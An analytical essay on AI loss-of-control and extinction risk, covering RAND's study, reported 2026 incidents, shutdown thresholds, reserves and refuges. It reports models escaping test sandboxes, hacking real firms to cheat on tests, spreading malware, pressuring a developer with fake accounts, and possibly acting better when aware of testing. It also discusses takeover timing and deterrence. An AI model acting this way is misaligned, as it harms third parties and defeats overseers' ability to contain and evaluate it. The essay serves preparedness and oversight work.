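In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and counted only the death of every human being as extinction. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether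 it would try.

An AI system probably could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people live in too many places for the blasts, fallout and cold to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and RAND's Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but RAND could not rule out a worse attack. Mass production of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, though RAND was unsure what AI would contribute, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

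In all three cases, the AI system would need the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Today's AI lacks the last of these, because a pandemic that killed the technicians would almost certainly also shut down the infrastructure that AI runs on.

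The study covers only three known methods, so it is weak evidence about methods a superintelligence might invent. It also sets a very high threshold. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied that an AI system that had taken control would probably keep it and could take as long as it liked to finish. This criticism is fair, and it means the most important period is the start of a crisis, while people can still regain control.

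Vermeer's recommendations would take away some of the means an attacker could use. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, limits on heat-trapping chemicals and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would be useful even without AI.

### What the 2026 incidents show

The best-documented 2026 tests in which models reached real outside systems differ in how the models got there and how long people took to notice.

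| Tests run by | How the models reached real systems | Time before the testers knew | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of a restricted environment | Unclear, perhaps a weekend | A break-in at one company |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | An outside partner had misconfigured the tests | Up to seven months | Several break-ins; malware ran on 15 systems |
| AISI | The testers had given them internet access | Up to three days | None found |

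*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them cheat on a test. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

Anthropic checked about 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents in July. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In one incident, a model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed (Horne, 2026, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*). A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

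Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs at AISI, according to Cyber Daily. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

These incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes attack real targets without being told to, and that their testers may be slow to find out. We can't infer much from them about how often this happens in ordinary use, because the tasks called for hacking and both Anthropic and AISI had switched off safeguards. None of these systems proved impossible to stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish "deviations", which are fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained, and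 "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. All the 2026 incidents look like deviations.

Newer models behaved better in these tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, good test results are weaker evidence of good behavior than they seem, and governments may get fewer warnings as models improve.

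An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before and that nobody can patch every escape route. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, concludes that people should also prepare for a world in which even the best containment is not good enough.

### How reserves could make a shutdown possible

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University accepts that people could not recover from some crises. His argument in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* concerns the others, in which they can regain control at a terrible price:

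1. AI systems depend on data centres, networks and electricity, so people can stop an uncontrolled system by cutting these off.
2. For a minor incident, it is enough to act at a single data centre. A serious one may require limits on whole networks, and the worst may require an emergency shutdown of power and industry.
3. The widest shutdown could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care, so a government should order it only if the AI system threatens at least as much damage.
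4. Stocks of food and medicine, and backup power for essential services, reduce the harm a shutdown does.
5. Leaders who know that their country can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

Preparation could therefore reduce the danger from AI without affecting any AI system directly. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already modelled how to feed people after infrastructure collapses.

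The claim about leaders is plausible but untested. Britain announced wage support on 20 March 2020 and its first COVID-19 lockdown three days later. This fits the claim, but rising infections would probably have forced a lockdown anyway.

The length of a shutdown matters as much as its extent. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore power and networks before they have dealt with the AI system, they will face the same problem again. Stocks therefore have to last until engineers have finished checking, and nobody knows how long that would take.

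### The threshold for a shutdown

Suppose a two-week shutdown of a region's power and networks would cause 100 units of harm today, but only 40 if the region first stocked up on food, medicine and fuel. Officials think there is a 50% chance that the alarm is genuine. If it is, a shutdown would prevent 80% of the harm. It is worthwhile if:

chance that the alarm is genuine × share of harm prevented × harm from the incident > harm from the shutdown

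| | Before preparation | After preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the shutdown | 100 | 40 |
| Smallest incident that justifies it, at 50% confidence | 250 | 100 |
| Confidence needed if the incident would do 200 units of harm | 63% | 25% |

If the incident would do 200 units of harm, an unprepared government has to wait until it is 63% sure, while a prepared one can act at 25%, possibly days earlier. Gruetzemacher's rule is simpler. It sets the threshold at roughly the damage the shutdown would do, but it is exact only if the alarm is certainly genuine and the shutdown works perfectly.

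The benefit of preparation also depends on what ministers would have done without it. If the incident would do 1,000 units of harm, a shutdown at 50% confidence is worthwhile with or without preparation, and preparation reduces the expected loss by 60 units if ministers would have ordered the shutdown anyway. But unprepared ministers might lose their nerve and do nothing, with an expected loss of 500 units. A prepared shutdown has an expected loss of 140 units, 40 from the shutdown itself and 100 from the harm it fails to prevent. Preparation then reduces the expected loss by 360 units, mostly because it changes the decision.

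### Late alarms, missing partners and mistakes

Late detection can cancel the whole benefit. If officials learn of the incident after most of the damage is done, a shutdown might prevent only 20% of the harm instead of 80%. At 50% confidence, even a prepared region should then order a shutdown only for an incident of at least 400 units, a higher threshold than the unprepared region had with a prompt alarm. Anthropic's seven-month delay suggests that this is a realistic worry, so governments might do more good by spending some of the money for reserves on detection.

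*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended inspectors inside AI companies, regular interviews with their staff, and a government hotline run by people who could recognise an AI emergency. In a step towards this, Anthropic has given the evaluation group METR wide access to investigate its incidents. But laws in California and New York require AI companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Booth, OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

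A shutdown may also require several countries to cooperate. Gruetzemacher concedes that if the system were running in many places, no country could manage a major incident alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. If five countries had to act together and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. The players in RAND's exercises wanted a channel to Beijing for a similar reason.

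A four-week shutdown fails if one participating country runs out of food after two weeks and turns its power back on, so rich countries have a selfish reason to help poorer ones build reserves.

The most uncomfortable objection is that making a shutdown less harmful makes mistaken shutdowns more likely. A government that acts at 25% confidence will be wrong three times out of four, and each mistake does 40 units of harm, probably including deaths. A hostile state might fake an alarm to provoke a shutdown. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions of loss of control could lead people to "cry wolf", and a public that had gone hungry during a needless shutdown might refuse to cooperate the next time.

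Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before the widest shutdown, and thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for it. This is sensible, but it conflicts with his hope that preparation will let leaders act early. Governments could ease the conflict by starting with reversible steps. Switching off one data centre for a few hours costs little, and officials may learn from what happens next whether they need to go further.

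### Would preparation deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher also claims that preparation could discourage an AI system from trying to take over. A country that can survive a long shutdown can credibly threaten one, which makes a takeover harder to plan and less likely to succeed.

Preparedness could delay a takeover attempt only if the AI system compares its chances now with its chances later. Suppose preparation cuts the chance that a takeover succeeds now from 30% to 10%. A system that expects a 20% chance next year would then wait. A system that expects its developers to replace it next month would gain nothing by waiting and might try anyway. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems in this position may take large risks.

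Even when deterrence works, it only delays the system, which still has the same goals. The delay is valuable if people use it to find the problem, but they may not know that they have deterred anything.

The 2026 incidents suggest that an AI system may be hard to deter. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A threat would have little effect on a system that behaved like that. Deterrence also requires a government to publicize that it could survive a shutdown while hiding the locations of its stores from the same opponent. Deterrence would be a welcome side effect of reserves, but it is too speculative to justify buying them.

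### Shelters and remote refuges

A refuge is a place where a group can live cut off from everyone else, such as a bunker, a remote island or a submarine. RAND's study gives some support for refuges, since it found that isolated communities were the main obstacle to extinction by disease.

| Disaster | Could a refuge outlast it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Yes, if it closes in time | Infection cannot get in |
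| Long blackout or emergency shutdown | Yes | It needs only enough supplies |
| Nuclear war | In some places | Fallout fades within weeks, but harvests could fail for years |
| Extreme heating by industrial gases | No | The gases last for centuries or longer |
| AI system that hunts survivors | Probably not | The danger does not end |

When influenza spread across the Pacific in 1918, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

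A refuge that people enter only after an alarm would not protect them from a disease that spreads silently for two months, because some of them would bring it in. Some people would have to live there all the time, and newcomers would first need to spend more than two months in a separate building. Food would be easier to arrange, since 100 people eating 600 grams of grain a day each would need about 44 tonnes for two years, or roughly two lorry loads. But reaching Vermeer's figure of a few thousand survivors would take dozens of such refuges, or a few inhabited islands that grow their own food.

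Refuges work badly against an enemy that can search for them. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, ends one of its storylines with an AI system that kills most people with biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this outcome is far from certain, because only one side in the scenario benefits from powerful AI. His objection is reasonable if the defenders have AI they can trust, but in a misalignment scenario they may not.

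An AI system hunting down people in refuges would need robots, fuel and repairs after most human workers had died. Refuges are therefore most useful against a system that can cause a catastrophe but still depends on people. Even then, they would only prevent extinction, and the survivors would still have to regain control of whatever was left.

### When no emergency arrives

Gradual disempowerment produces no clear emergency that would prompt people to draw on stockpiles. Gruetzemacher includes it among "accidental" losses of control, for which he generally recommends automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. It is hard to say at what point a loss of human influence spread over years should trigger a cut-off, whereas the speed of a market crash can be measured.

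His argument about the harm of a shutdown still applies when that harm builds slowly. As firms and agencies hand over more work to AI, switching it off does more damage. If that damage grows by 15% a year, a shutdown that would do 40 units of damage now would do about 80 in five years and 160 in ten. Eventually only a catastrophe would justify one, even though nobody had decided to give up the option. Stockpiling food would do little to slow this, because the added damage would come from work that people no longer knew how to do.

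A union's strike fund can improve its members' pay even if they never strike, because the employer knows they could. The ability to live without AI for a month might similarly give citizens some influence over the companies and officials who run it. But a union has to call a strike, and under gradual disempowerment citizens could still have that ability when nobody had the authority or the wish to use it.

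### Shutdown plans and refuges in each scenario

| Measure | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, medicine and power for a shutdown | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Plans to switch off a single data centre | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Plans for a wide emergency shutdown | Irrelevant | Harmful | Keeps it if redesigned |
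| Shelters and remote refuges | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |

If AI spreads slowly, supplies bought for a shutdown would be just as useful in a storm or a war, and refuges would still protect people from natural pandemics. Operators would sometimes need to switch off a faulty AI system, but would have little reason to cut power to a whole region.

In the rapid takeoff scenario, no AI system is out of control, so a wide shutdown to stop one would always be a mistake. It would also be damaging, because hospitals and food suppliers would depend on AI far more than they do now. But officials could not be sure which scenario they were in, and might reasonably keep the shutdown plan despite this risk. Plans for a single data centre would need frequent updates as essential services moved onto new machines.

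In a sudden misalignment crisis, governments would need enough supplies for the likely length of a shutdown, agreements with other countries, and a way to order the shutdown without using the suspect systems. Refuges would need permanent residents. These measures would help only against a system that people could still stop or outlast.
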